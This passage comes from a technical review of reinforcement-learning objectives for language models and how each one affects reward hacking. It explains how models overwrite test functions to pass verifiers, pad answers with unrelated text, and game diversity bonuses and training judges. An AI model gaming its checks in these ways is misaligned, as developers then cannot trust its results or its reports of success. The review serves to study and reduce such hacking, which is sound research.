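If the exploit and the correct modes all earn a reward of 1, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the exploit's share of accepted outputs stays at 4.8% whatever the penalty strength β. Changing β affects only the acceptance rate, which is 42% at β = 1 and 99.98% at β = 0.1.

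This changes when the rewards are unequal. Suppose a verifier sets the reward to the fraction of tests passed, and programs that leave the tests intact get 0.5 while a program that overwrites them gets 1.

| β | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 2% | 69% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 5% | 56% | 12% |
| 0.23 | 53% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% | 0.3% | 88% |

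The share of rollouts that do the work honestly peaks at about 53%, near β = 0.23. Weakening the penalty beyond that point continues to raise the average reward, but the extra reward comes from the exploit.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a policy can lose diversity simply by reaching this optimum. They compare two outputs under G:

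$$\log\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about $10^{43}$. When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so the odds stay at their starting value.

"Collapse" accurately describes what happens when rewards are unequal. When rewards are equal, the optimum has the same PCMD among accepted outputs as the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure if the reference model is lopsided, because they call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. But if the rare output is an exploit, a developer would want to keep the lopsided mix.

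Training can fail to reach the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a three-billion-parameter model for answering either 1 or 2. Under an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts that the model would keep its starting mix of the two answers, so these runs lost more diversity than the objective required.

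Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They prove that an ideal update, which adjusts probabilities directly, preserves the relative shares of accepted outputs when rewards are 0 and 1. The softmax gradient instead favours the leading mode, even without noise. They also show, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, that sampling noise lowers entropy on average even if its average effect on the parameters is zero.

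For a rare exploit, this kind of noise would leave the outcome to chance. If the expected hacked share stays at 1 in 21 (4.8%) but every run ends with a single mode, about one run in 21 would be entirely hacked and the others would contain no exploit. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, which limits drift among accepted outputs while restricting the acceptance rate less. If this penalty kept the starting mix perfectly, every run would have a hacked share of 4.8%.

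### Forward KL and rehearsal

The penalty above is the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the policy favours outputs that the reference rarely produces. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), is large when the policy abandons outputs that the reference produces often. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum has a different form,

$$G_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)},$$

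where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. Equal rewards again leave the hacked share at 4.8%. If the exploit earns 1 and honest work 0.5, the share at β = 0.1 is 96%, compared with 88% for reverse KL.

The two penalties differ most for an exploit that the starting model almost never uses. Suppose such an exploit grows from one in a million rollouts to half of them, while the probabilities of all other behaviours shrink in proportion. The reverse KL divergence is then 6.2 and the forward KL divergence 0.69. At β = 0.1 the penalties are 0.62 and 0.07, compared with a reward of 1 for a success. Forward KL therefore does little to prevent the model from adopting a newly discovered exploit.

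In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce DPH-RL, which uses forward KL and the related Jensen–Shannon divergence to make a policy rehearse what it could do before training. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and SQL. An appendix explains that the forward-KL version is equivalent to training on "perfect" trajectories sampled from the starting policy. If the verifier decides which trajectories are perfect, one in 21 would be an exploit in the running example. This kind of rehearsal preserves the frequencies in the starting policy's samples, unlike replay methods that weight stored modes equally.

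Updating the reference policy during training can improve accuracy. In *DyJR* (2026), a method anchored to recent versions of the policy scored 34.1 on average, compared with 31.7 when the reference was fixed. But a moving reference gives less protection against an exploit that earns extra reward. With reverse KL at β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.5, reaching the optimum multiplies the exploit's odds by 1.65. If each round's optimum becomes the reference for the next, ten rounds multiply the odds by 148 and bring the hacked share to 88%, the same as one round at β = 0.1. DyJR uses a different divergence, so this calculation illustrates the risk of a moving reference but doesn't predict how that method would behave.

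### Entropy bonuses count texts

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference gives every output the same probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity behind this:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=H(\pi)+\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi_0(a).$$

If π₀ is uniform, the last sum is a constant. With a bonus of strength τ on the entropy of whole outputs, the best policy is therefore proportional to $e^{R(y)/\tau}$ and does not depend on the starting probabilities.

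The same paper concludes that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, since every action keeps a non-zero probability. That guarantee is weak because the probability can be negligible. With τ = 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.5 between two outputs, the output with the lower reward is $2\times10^{-22}$ times as likely as the other. Exploits also keep a non-zero probability.

A mode usually contains many texts, and the bonus gives more probability to modes with more of them. An exploit that replaces the test function makes almost any accompanying program acceptable, so it can have far more accepted texts than a correct algorithm. With four correct modes and one exploit earning equal rewards, the exploit's optimal share would be 20% if each mode were a single text, but 75% if each correct mode had 1,000 texts and the exploit had 12,000.

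An entropy bonus also keeps probability on rejected outputs. The exact optimum approaches a policy with all its probability on correct outputs only as τ goes to zero, although Lochab and colleagues state that the best policy reaches this point at a small enough τ. At τ = 0.1, a rejected output is 0.000045 times as likely as an accepted one. With five accepted outputs and a million rejected ones, 90% of the probability would go to rejected outputs.

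Developers usually apply the bonus to the next-token distribution at sampled positions, so training need not approach this optimum. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, show why training that does raise entropy may still not help. One policy puts 49% and 1% of its probability on two correct modes, and 25% on each of two kinds of failure. Another puts 25% on each correct mode, and 49% and 1% on the failures. Both have the same entropy and accuracy, but only the second regularly uses both solutions.

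The measured benefits of an entropy bonus are small. Lochab and colleagues compared GRPO with and without the bonus on three models, and it raised average pass@64 by 0.2, 2.1 and 0.6 percentage points. With the bonus, an equation-based measure of diversity among correct solutions fell from 0.182 to 0.154, although such measures also react to changes in notation. In DyJR's comparison, average accuracy was 29.7 with the bonus and 29.8 without it. Neither comparison measured hacking.

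### Matching a distribution of rewards

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) sample objects in proportion to a reward instead of searching for the best one. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea to language models. Its target distribution is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$ times the reference model's probabilities, where $r$ is the reward. Because β multiplies the reward here, whereas with a KL penalty the reward is divided by β, a FlowRL β of 10 corresponds to a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

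With that conversion, the target is the same as the KL-regularised optimum. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *GFlowRL* for their simplified version of the method, provided it doesn't divide log-probabilities by response length. So the hacked share at the optimum is still 4.8% when rewards are equal, and 88% when the exploit earns 1 and honest work earns 0.5.

Both methods do divide by length in practice, to stabilise training on long responses. For GFlowRL, the idealised fixed point then becomes

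$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{|y|(\beta r(y)-c)},$$

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is a constant for the prompt. Liu and colleagues expect little distortion because responses to one reasoning problem tend to have similar lengths. Exploits may be an exception. With equal rewards and almost no rejected outputs, the hacked share in the running example is 2.2% if the exploit is half as long as the correct solutions and 17% if it is twice as long.

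Length also magnifies differences in reward. At GFlowRL's default β of 8, a reward gap of 0.001 between two 1,000-token responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward response by about 3,000. With graded rewards, this fixed point could be nearly as concentrated as the result of plain reward maximisation.

How closely training approaches these targets is uncertain. FlowRL uses a small network to estimate the constant that normalises the target. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network's output with random numbers, average accuracy on mathematics was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original, so FlowRL's improvement over GRPO can't depend on estimating that constant well. A language-model judge rated the diversity of solutions at 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating doesn't distinguish between approaches that solve the task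 as intended and those that fool the verifier.

GFlowRL also includes a test with noisy rewards, in which a model learns to write prompts that make other models produce harmful answers. FlowRL failed to converge, while GFlowRL trained stably and succeeded in 82.5% and 79.5% of attempts on two benchmarks, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier method. This is evidence of stability under noise, which is different from resistance to exploits because random errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, whereas an exploit earns the same undeserved reward each time. Classifiers also judged the attacks in the final evaluation, so the success rates don't show how often an attack merely fooled a classifier.

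### Equal weight on everything accepted

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, aims directly for an even distribution. For a prompt with acceptance rate P, it maximises

$$\log P-\tau\,\text{KL}(U\|q),$$

where q is the policy's distribution among accepted outputs and U is the uniform distribution over them. Lochab and colleagues prove that the only optimum accepts every rollout and uses all accepted outputs equally. They call these outputs correct, but define correctness by the verifier's verdict.

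With four correct modes and one exploit, the hacked share at the optimum is 20%, regardless of its starting value. If the exploit counts as three modes, for example because there are three ways to overwrite the tests, the share is 3/7, or 43%. The formal objective is defined over individual outputs rather than modes, so an exploit with many accepted wordings could again receive a much larger share.

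UCPO's update gives rare successes more weight because it mixes equal weights for accepted rollouts with weights inversely proportional to their probability. Suppose eight rollouts pass, seven from correct modes with 5% probability each and one from an exploit with 1% probability. The exploit would get 27% of the total positive weight under UCPO with τ = 0.5, compared with 12.5% under GRPO.

Jin and colleagues use a related rule that depends on the pass rate. When few rollouts pass, it reinforces unusual accepted responses more strongly, and when most pass, it reinforces common ones less. The rule would therefore give extra reinforcement to an exploit found once on a hard problem and reduce it for one that had become routine.

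GX-Chen and colleagues reach an even distribution by changing the reward. Their method, MARA, picks the accepted output z that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other output above a reward threshold

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

At β = 0.1, MARA would raise the exploit's reward in the running example from 1 to 1.16, because the exploit is five times rarer than a correct mode, and its share would rise from 4.8% to 20%. But if honest work earns 0.5 and the threshold is also 0.5, MARA removes the exploit's reward advantage and cuts its share from 88% to 20%. With a threshold of 0.9, honest work doesn't qualify and the exploit's share stays at 88%.

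Another option is to make probability proportional to reward. Sinha and colleagues do this by dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, and they use a KL penalty only to control how far the policy moves from the reference. Without the penalty, the exploit has 20% of the probability if all rewards are equal, and 33% if the exploit earns 1 and each correct mode earns 0.5.

The table compares the optimal hacked shares, treating each mode as a single output and leaving out length normalisation.

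| Objective | Equal rewards | Exploit earns 1, correct work 0.5 | Equal rewards, exploit split into three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL at β = 0.1, or the equivalent FlowRL target | 4.8% | 88% | 4.8% |
| Forward KL at β = 0.1 | 4.8% | 96% | 4.8% |
| Entropy bonus at τ = 0.1 | 20% | 97% | 43% |
| Probability proportional to reward | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| Equal weight on all accepted modes | 20% | 20% | 43% |

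Lochab and colleagues prove that when some accepted outputs stop working, equal weighting keeps the most probability on those that still work, in the worst case. If a developer closes the loophole, a uniform policy over the five modes still succeeds 80% of the time. But the theorem assumes that any accepted output might stop working. A developer who suspects that the rare ones will stop working would do better to keep the starting mix, which would still succeed 95% of the time in this example.

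### Experiments that measured hacking

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) comes close to testing the KL calculation directly. It studies how training on one prompt changes hacking on others, and varies the strength of the KL penalty. In one setting, after training without a strong penalty, the hacked share was about 10 percentage points lower than among the starting model's accepted outputs. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned the hacked share to the starting model's level, as the formula predicts, and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% over ten seeds.

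The KL penalty was harmful there because training was already suppressing the exploit, and the penalty pulled the model back towards its starting mix of behaviours. In another setting of the same experiments, GRPO increased the hacked share by 66 points, so the same pull should help. Whether a KL penalty reduces hacking therefore depends on whether training without it would increase or reduce the exploit.

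*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a KL penalty on a larger model and a more realistic exploit. A four-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on programming problems that had the `run_tests()` loophole from the SimHack runs. A response counts as hacking if it defines a test function that passes by itself and the submitted solution is wrong. The table gives results under the system prompt used in training.

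| Training | Accuracy | Responses that hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under a different system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary KL penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the improvement in accuracy. Averaged over four system prompts, accuracy rose by 4.5 points with GRPO and by 0.8 with the penalty. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the size of the lost improvement is uncertain, but the difference in hacking is far too large to be noise.

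This partly fits the KL formula, because the starting model never hacked in the evaluation and a policy that kept its mix of accepted outputs would hardly ever hack either. But the formula also predicts a high acceptance rate at the penalty weight of 0.05, and the policy was far from the optimum it describes. The result is better evidence that a strong penalty slows all learning than that preserving diversity prevents exploits.

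Zhao and colleagues got a better result by training the model under one system prompt and applying the penalty only to its behaviour under its default system prompt. The model kept its gain in accuracy with almost no hacking. They chose reverse KL because it penalises outputs that the starting model rarely produces, such as a newly found exploit. They suggest that discouraging the exploit under one prompt makes it less likely under others, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it. Their table has no diversity index, so it is unclear whether the method also preserved several correct approaches.

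Neither study compared the objectives designed to preserve diversity. No published trial appears to have compared them while measuring both the hacked share and the number of distinct exploits.

### A trial that could decide the matter

A decisive trial would train the same model on the same problems with the same loopholes, changing only the objective. It would compare plain GRPO against an entropy bonus, reverse KL, forward-KL rehearsal, GFlowRL and UCPO, each at several strengths. The number of rollouts per prompt should stay fixed, because it affected when hacking became dominant in SimHack's data.

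*Countdown-Code* (2026) could be used to compare the objectives. It tracks true reward separately from the reward used in training, and measures hacking as a share of the samples that pass the visible tests. It also trains some models directly by reinforcement learning and others after supervised fine-tuning. Researchers could use the fine-tuning stage to vary how common the exploit is before reinforcement learning. If the starting hacked share rises from 5% to 33%, the share after reinforcement learning should rise with it under a KL penalty but stay the same under equal weighting.

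The environment needs several loopholes, or there would be only one exploit to find. It also needs a hidden check that identifies which exploit a rollout uses. The main outcomes would be:

- the hacked share among accepted rollouts;
- the number of distinct exploits in a fixed number of hacked rollouts, such as 16, so that more hacking doesn't automatically mean a higher count;
- the true success rate, and PCMD among correct rollouts only.

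Researchers should compare the objectives' hacked shares at equal true success rates. Otherwise an objective could look safe because the policy had learned little, as in Zhao and colleagues' runs with an ordinary KL penalty. Researchers should also do control runs of each objective with the loopholes closed, to check that it preserves correct approaches.

The trial would need many seeds, since an exploit may take over in some runs and disappear in others. If exploits took over in half the GRPO runs and a fifth of the runs under another objective, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 39 runs per objective. Testing six objectives at one strength each, which a pilot could select, would then take 234 runs, fewer than the 325 that Deng and colleagues recorded for SimHack.

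If an objective lowered the hacked share at the same true success rate and kept PCMD high among correct rollouts, preserving diversity would have reduced hacking. If the hacked share stayed the same while the number of distinct exploits rose, the objective would only have spread hacking over more exploits. If the hacked share fell but the number of distinct exploits rose, the result would be mixed, because developers would have more loopholes to close even though the policy used them less.

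## Rewards for diversity and how models game them

Adding a measure of diversity to the reward is a direct way to keep a policy varied, and that variety can be useful. Lee and colleagues took sets of 16 attempts by a three-billion-parameter model and compared sets that used a single approach with sets spread over four. Spreading the attempts raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 58.1% to 64.9%, although a single attempt was on average no better. But once a measure is part of the reward, training favours anything that raises it, including changes that add no new approach. A diversity bonus therefore makes reward hacking possible even if the verifier is always correct.

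### Paying for volume in embedding space

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, introduced a method called DQO (diversity quality optimization). For each prompt, the policy writes k responses, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector of length 1. A matrix L holds the cosine similarity of every pair. Apart from the usual KL penalty, training maximises

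$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i)+\alpha\log\det L ,$$

where r is the reward for quality and α sets the weight of diversity. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two responses with similarity s it equals 1 − s², which is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the practical version adds the identity matrix I to L. It also credits each response only with its own contribution, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the determinant with that response to the determinant without it. In a group of four, the contribution ranges from 0.22 for a response identical to the other three to 0.69 for a response unrelated to them.

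Chen and colleagues prefer the determinant to an average of pairwise distances because an average can be high when the responses form just two clusters. For example, four vectors, two pointing one way and two the opposite way, have an average cosine distance of 1.33, the same as four vectors spread evenly like the corners of a tetrahedron. The determinant of L + I is 5 for the two clusters and 12.7 for the evenly spread vectors.

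In a small test, Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers from each version. After plain GRPO, 97 of the answers were Tokyo. With a bonus for average distance, the model named four cities, and 85 of the answers were New Orleans or Asheville. With a bonus for the determinant, it named eleven cities, most often Budapest, with 45 answers. The Hill numbers of order 2 are 1.06, 2.64 and 3.42 respectively.

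On 17 of 18 prompts from broader tasks, people also rated DQO's responses as more diverse than those of a model trained on quality alone. Chen and colleagues say a language-model judge's ratings correlate highly with these human ratings, but the correlation computed from their table is only 0.41.

### Irrelevant text after the answer

DQO failed on GSM8K's school-level word problems when the quality reward depended only on the final answer (an outcome reward). The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then began an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

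The outcome reward doesn't depend on anything after the answer, but the embedding covers the whole response. Suppose four correct solutions have a pairwise similarity of 0.95, and adding unrelated endings reduces it to 0.5. Each response's diversity contribution then rises from 0.27 to 0.56, even though each response still solves the problem the same way.

Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that off-topic text would earn less. The model then wrote endings that resembled the prompt. For example, it correctly added up the hours that a man called Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, then invented and solved a new problem about walking Bobby's dog.

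*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same exploit with a simpler bonus, which measured the share of a response's four-word sequences that occur in no other response. On competition mathematics, the model often added text in another language or reflections on the problem. In one response, it gave its boxed answer, then described what it had learned, listed similar problems and rated the difficulty. Average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without a bonus.

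Chen and colleagues stopped the exploit in DQO by replacing the outcome reward with a reward model, a learned model that scores the entire response. With the reward model, DQO scored 76.3% at pass@1 and 91.2% at pass@10, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for GRPO. They acknowledge that needing a reward model limits the method, since developers usually train reasoning models on outcome rewards.

Using a reward model does not protect quality either if the diversity bonus is too strong. On an instruction-following task, reducing the weight of the identity matrix from 1 to 0.1 made the diversity term much stricter. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the reward model's score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

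DQO is also the embedding-based method that Lee and colleagues tested. It left their smaller model with about as many approaches as plain GRPO, and it did worse than GRPO on their seven-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, approach coverage among 16 correct solutions was 1.51 with DQO and 1.76 with GRPO, and pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 31.9% with DQO and 37.1% with GRPO. These are single runs, but they give no sign that the bonus preserved approaches.

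### DIVER and its safeguards

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) anticipated that models could exploit a diversity bonus. Their method, DIVER, adds one of two bonuses to the verifier's reward. The textual bonus is one minus a response's average BLEU overlap with the other responses. The equation bonus is the share of a response's equations that appear in no other response.

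DIVER has three safeguards. It caps the bonus, reduces its weight λ as training proceeds, and pays it only to correct responses. If $d_i$ is the diversity of response i and σ is the cap, a correct response earns

$$1+\lambda\min(d_i,\sigma),$$

and a wrong one earns 0.

Hu and colleagues found that training remained stable when they rewarded diversity only in correct responses. When they rewarded diversity in wrong responses, either alone or together with diversity in correct ones, responses became far longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor.

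DIVER also presents a theorem that its diversity bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem relies on potential-based shaping, an older technique in which the extra rewards along a rollout cancel out. In DIVER, they instead add up to the diversity of the finished response. A correct response with a diversity of 0.9 therefore earns more in total than one with a diversity of 0.1, so the best policy does change.

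The declining weight also protects less than it appears to, because of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If every rollout in a group passes and none reaches the cap, the advantage of rollout i is

$$\frac{(1+\lambda d_i)-(1+\lambda\bar d)}{\lambda\,\text{sd}(d)}=\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\text{sd}(d)},$$

where $\bar d$ is the group's average diversity and sd(d) its standard deviation. The weight λ cancels, so lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 changes nothing. On problems that the policy always solves, it trains on the diversity measure alone, at full strength, until λ is practically zero.

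DIVER improved accuracy. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the average over six mathematics benchmarks was 42.3 with the textual bonus and 43.0 with the equation bonus, compared with 40.7 for a GRPO variant that encourages exploration by loosening the cap on updates. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the averages were 58.4, 56.5 and 55.2, in the same order. The largest reported gain in pass@32, 6.7 points on the AIME 2025 competition, equals two of the 30 problems.

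Hu and colleagues used a language-model judge to rate responses for completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, and it ranked DIVER's responses best in 76.4% of cases. They conclude from this that their measures capture more than surface variation, but none of the four criteria shows whether two responses use different approaches.

Lee and colleagues tested that directly by splitting textual diversity into two parts. Let a be the share of pairs of solutions that use the same approach, w the average textual distance within those pairs, and b the average distance between solutions that use different approaches. Textual diversity is then

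$$D=aw+(1-a)b .$$

Suppose training raises the chance that two solutions share an approach (a) from 60% to 70%, the average distance between solutions that share an approach (w) from 0.50 to 0.70, and the average distance between solutions with different approaches (b) from 0.70 to 0.75. The average distance across all pairs, D = aw + (1 − a)b, then rises from 0.58 to 0.715, even though the chance that two solutions differ in approach falls from 40% to 30%.

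Similarly, in DIVER, 80.6% of the rise in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach. The equation measure also rose sharply among solutions that shared an approach, but stayed fairly stable in sets that mixed two approaches.

For the three-billion-parameter model, approach coverage over three seeds averaged 1.61 with the textual bonus, 1.75 with the equation bonus and 1.71 with plain GRPO, all well below the starting model's 2.30. For the seven-billion-parameter model, coverage ended at 1.52 and 1.57 with the two bonuses, lower than the 1.76 with plain GRPO. The safeguards kept the policy correct, but it could still earn the bonus by rewording and rearranging the approaches it already used most.

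### Paying for a judge's verdict

Lee and colleagues directly rewarded rollouts for using less common approaches. During training, they had a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sort each problem's correct rollouts by approach. They gave each of these rollouts a larger bonus when fewer rollouts shared its approach, and otherwise kept DIVER's set-up. They tried three formulas for the bonus, where n is the number of correct rollouts with the same approach.

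They scored the results with GPT-5.2, the judge they had checked against human labels and had not used in training. The table shows approach coverage as measured by each judge, and pass@1 on OlympiadBench.

| Training of the three-billion-parameter model | Coverage, Qwen (judge used in training) | Coverage, GPT-5.2 (held out) | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 | 15.2% |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 | 27.8% |
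| Bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.66 | 1.43 | 29.7% |
| Bonus of $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$ | 1.79 | 1.50 | 29.4% |
| Bonus of $1/n$ | 1.71 | 1.49 | 29.5% |

All three bonuses left fewer approaches than plain GRPO did, according to the held-out judge. With the square-root bonus, coverage fell by 18% on the training judge's count and by 38% on the held-out judge's, so anyone relying on the training judge would have underestimated the loss.

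With these formulas, a policy could gain reward from the judge's errors. If eight correct solutions use one approach, each earns 0.35 under the square-root bonus. If a change of notation leads the judge to split them into two groups of four, each earns 0.50. Using a real second approach for four of the solutions would earn no more, and the policy would risk getting the answer wrong.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned the training judge's preferences. The main evidence is that Qwen, the training judge, counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 for the starting model and for GRPO, but more for all three policies trained on its verdicts. However, the policies weren't very good at raising Qwen's count, since two of them barely differed from GRPO and one was slightly below it.

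The trial used a single model size, and its human labels were for solutions that other models wrote before any such training. Human labels for pairs on which the two judges disagree would show more directly whether Qwen's extra approaches were spurious. The loss itself is unlikely to be noise, because all three results are more than two standard deviations (estimated from the GRPO runs) below GRPO's three-seed average.

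### DARLING and the evidence in favour

The most favourable results come from DARLING, the main method of Li and colleagues. It trains a classifier to decide whether two responses are semantically equivalent, then scores each response by the share of other responses in its group that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, those two each score 2/3 and the others score 1. DARLING scales this score to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the reward for quality. A wrong mathematical answer has a quality reward of 0, so its total reward is 0 however unusual it is.

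For open-ended requests, a reward model supplied the quality score. The table compares the results with those of GRPO. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with a fixed set of reference responses and corrects for length. The last column gives the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a test of variety across repeated samples.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct responses |
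|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The gains in quality are convincing because GPT-4o, which judged the win rates, was not used in training. The gains in diversity are less certain. NoveltyBench counts distinct responses with a classifier trained on human labels, and Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on labels from the same collection, so the two may share mistakes. DARLING's classifier also agreed with people on only 78% of held-out pairs. Still, replacing it with the four-word-sequence bonus gave a similar win rate but only 3.59 distinct responses on the smaller model, so the semantic signal did contribute to diversity.

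Part of DARLING's success comes from omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues argue that this division magnifies small, noisy differences in reward. When they restored it for the smaller model, the number of distinct responses dropped from 5.49 to 3.35.

DARLING also outperformed GRPO on four competition-mathematics benchmarks. Its average pass@1 was 26.9% against GRPO's 23.4% for a four-billion-parameter model, and 36.1% against 32.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. (The paper's text gives the larger model's gain as 1.9 points, but its table gives 3.9.) Average pass@128 was higher by 7.6 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger. Neither pass@1 nor pass@128 measures how many different approaches a model takes to a problem.

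The mathematics classifier learned from labels by another language model, which was instructed to count differences in crucial intermediate steps as well. DARLING can therefore reward variety within what Lee and colleagues would call one approach. Testing DARLING with their held-out judge would show how much of its variety meets the stricter definition.

Multiplying by diversity, like UCPO's extra weight for rare successes, can reinforce an exploit that the verifier accepts. Suppose six of eight rollouts pass using algebra, one passes using an exploit and one fails, and the classifier treats these as three different kinds of response. If the scaling doesn't change the scores, each algebraic solution earns 2/7 and the exploit earns 1. The group's average is 0.34, so the exploit's advantage is +0.66 and each algebraic solution's is −0.05. A valid geometric proof in place of the exploit would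 get the same advantage.

### Patterns that the bonus misses

Reading samples can reveal repetition or superficial variety that a diversity score misses. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says no explanation is needed. Before training, the larger model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers, which gave the user more choice, but it added a long justification each time despite the request. When asked to pick a number, it usually chose different numbers, but three of its four answers included a claim to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model pads its answers or invents such claims.

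Stories can share a pattern even when their wording, names and settings differ. GPT-4o-mini rated DQO's stories 0.8 for diversity and those from ordinary training 0.4. According to its assessment, DQO's stories had a good range of characters and professions, but the stories repeatedly featured retired people reflecting on their past.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a study from a 2026 ICML workshop, examined two patterns in creative writing: the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls over a story) and the opening type (the kind of beginning it has). Both became less varied even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. A preliminary diagnosis attributes this to hidden preferences in the training signal, which the model exploited and training then amplified. If a reward slightly favours hopeful endings, for instance, a bonus for varied wording does not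 encourage sad ones.

### Choosing measures that training hasn't touched

A rise in the metric a method was trained on shows only that the optimisation worked, so the method should be judged on other metrics. The same applies to quality. Chen and colleagues, for example, measure quality on their open-ended tasks with the reward model that trained the policy. In image generation, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a diversity bonus only to high-quality samples and checks the results on metrics that training didn't use.

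A held-out measure should have different weaknesses from the training measure. The same outputs can mislead two classifiers trained on the same labels, or two embedding models that both respond to wording. For reasoning tasks, approach coverage scored by a separately validated judge is a better test than a second text metric.

When a judge supplies the reward, a held-out judge from another developer should score the same rollouts throughout training, and researchers should track the ratio of the training judge's count to the held-out judge's. In Lee and colleagues' trial, this ratio was 0.88 before training and rose to between 1.14 and 1.19 after training on the judge's verdicts. After plain GRPO it was 0.95, which shows how far the ratio moves when neither judge's approval is rewarded.

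Researchers should not use the held-out judge to choose the bonus weight or the best checkpoint, because repeated selection would tune the method to that judge too. If they need a judge for those choices, they should keep another for the final result.

Researchers also need to read samples, starting with the rollouts that earned the largest bonus, where exploits are likely to be most common. Changes are easier to spot when early and late rollouts for the same prompts are compared. For problems with a final answer, researchers can also measure the share of each response that comes after the answer first appears. A rise in that share would have revealed both the coin problem's unrelated ending and the invented problem about Bobby's dog.

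Removing the text after the answer before computing the bonus would block that exploit, but a model could put the filler before the answer instead. Researchers therefore need to read the outputs again after each fix, as Chen and colleagues found when they added similarity to the prompt.
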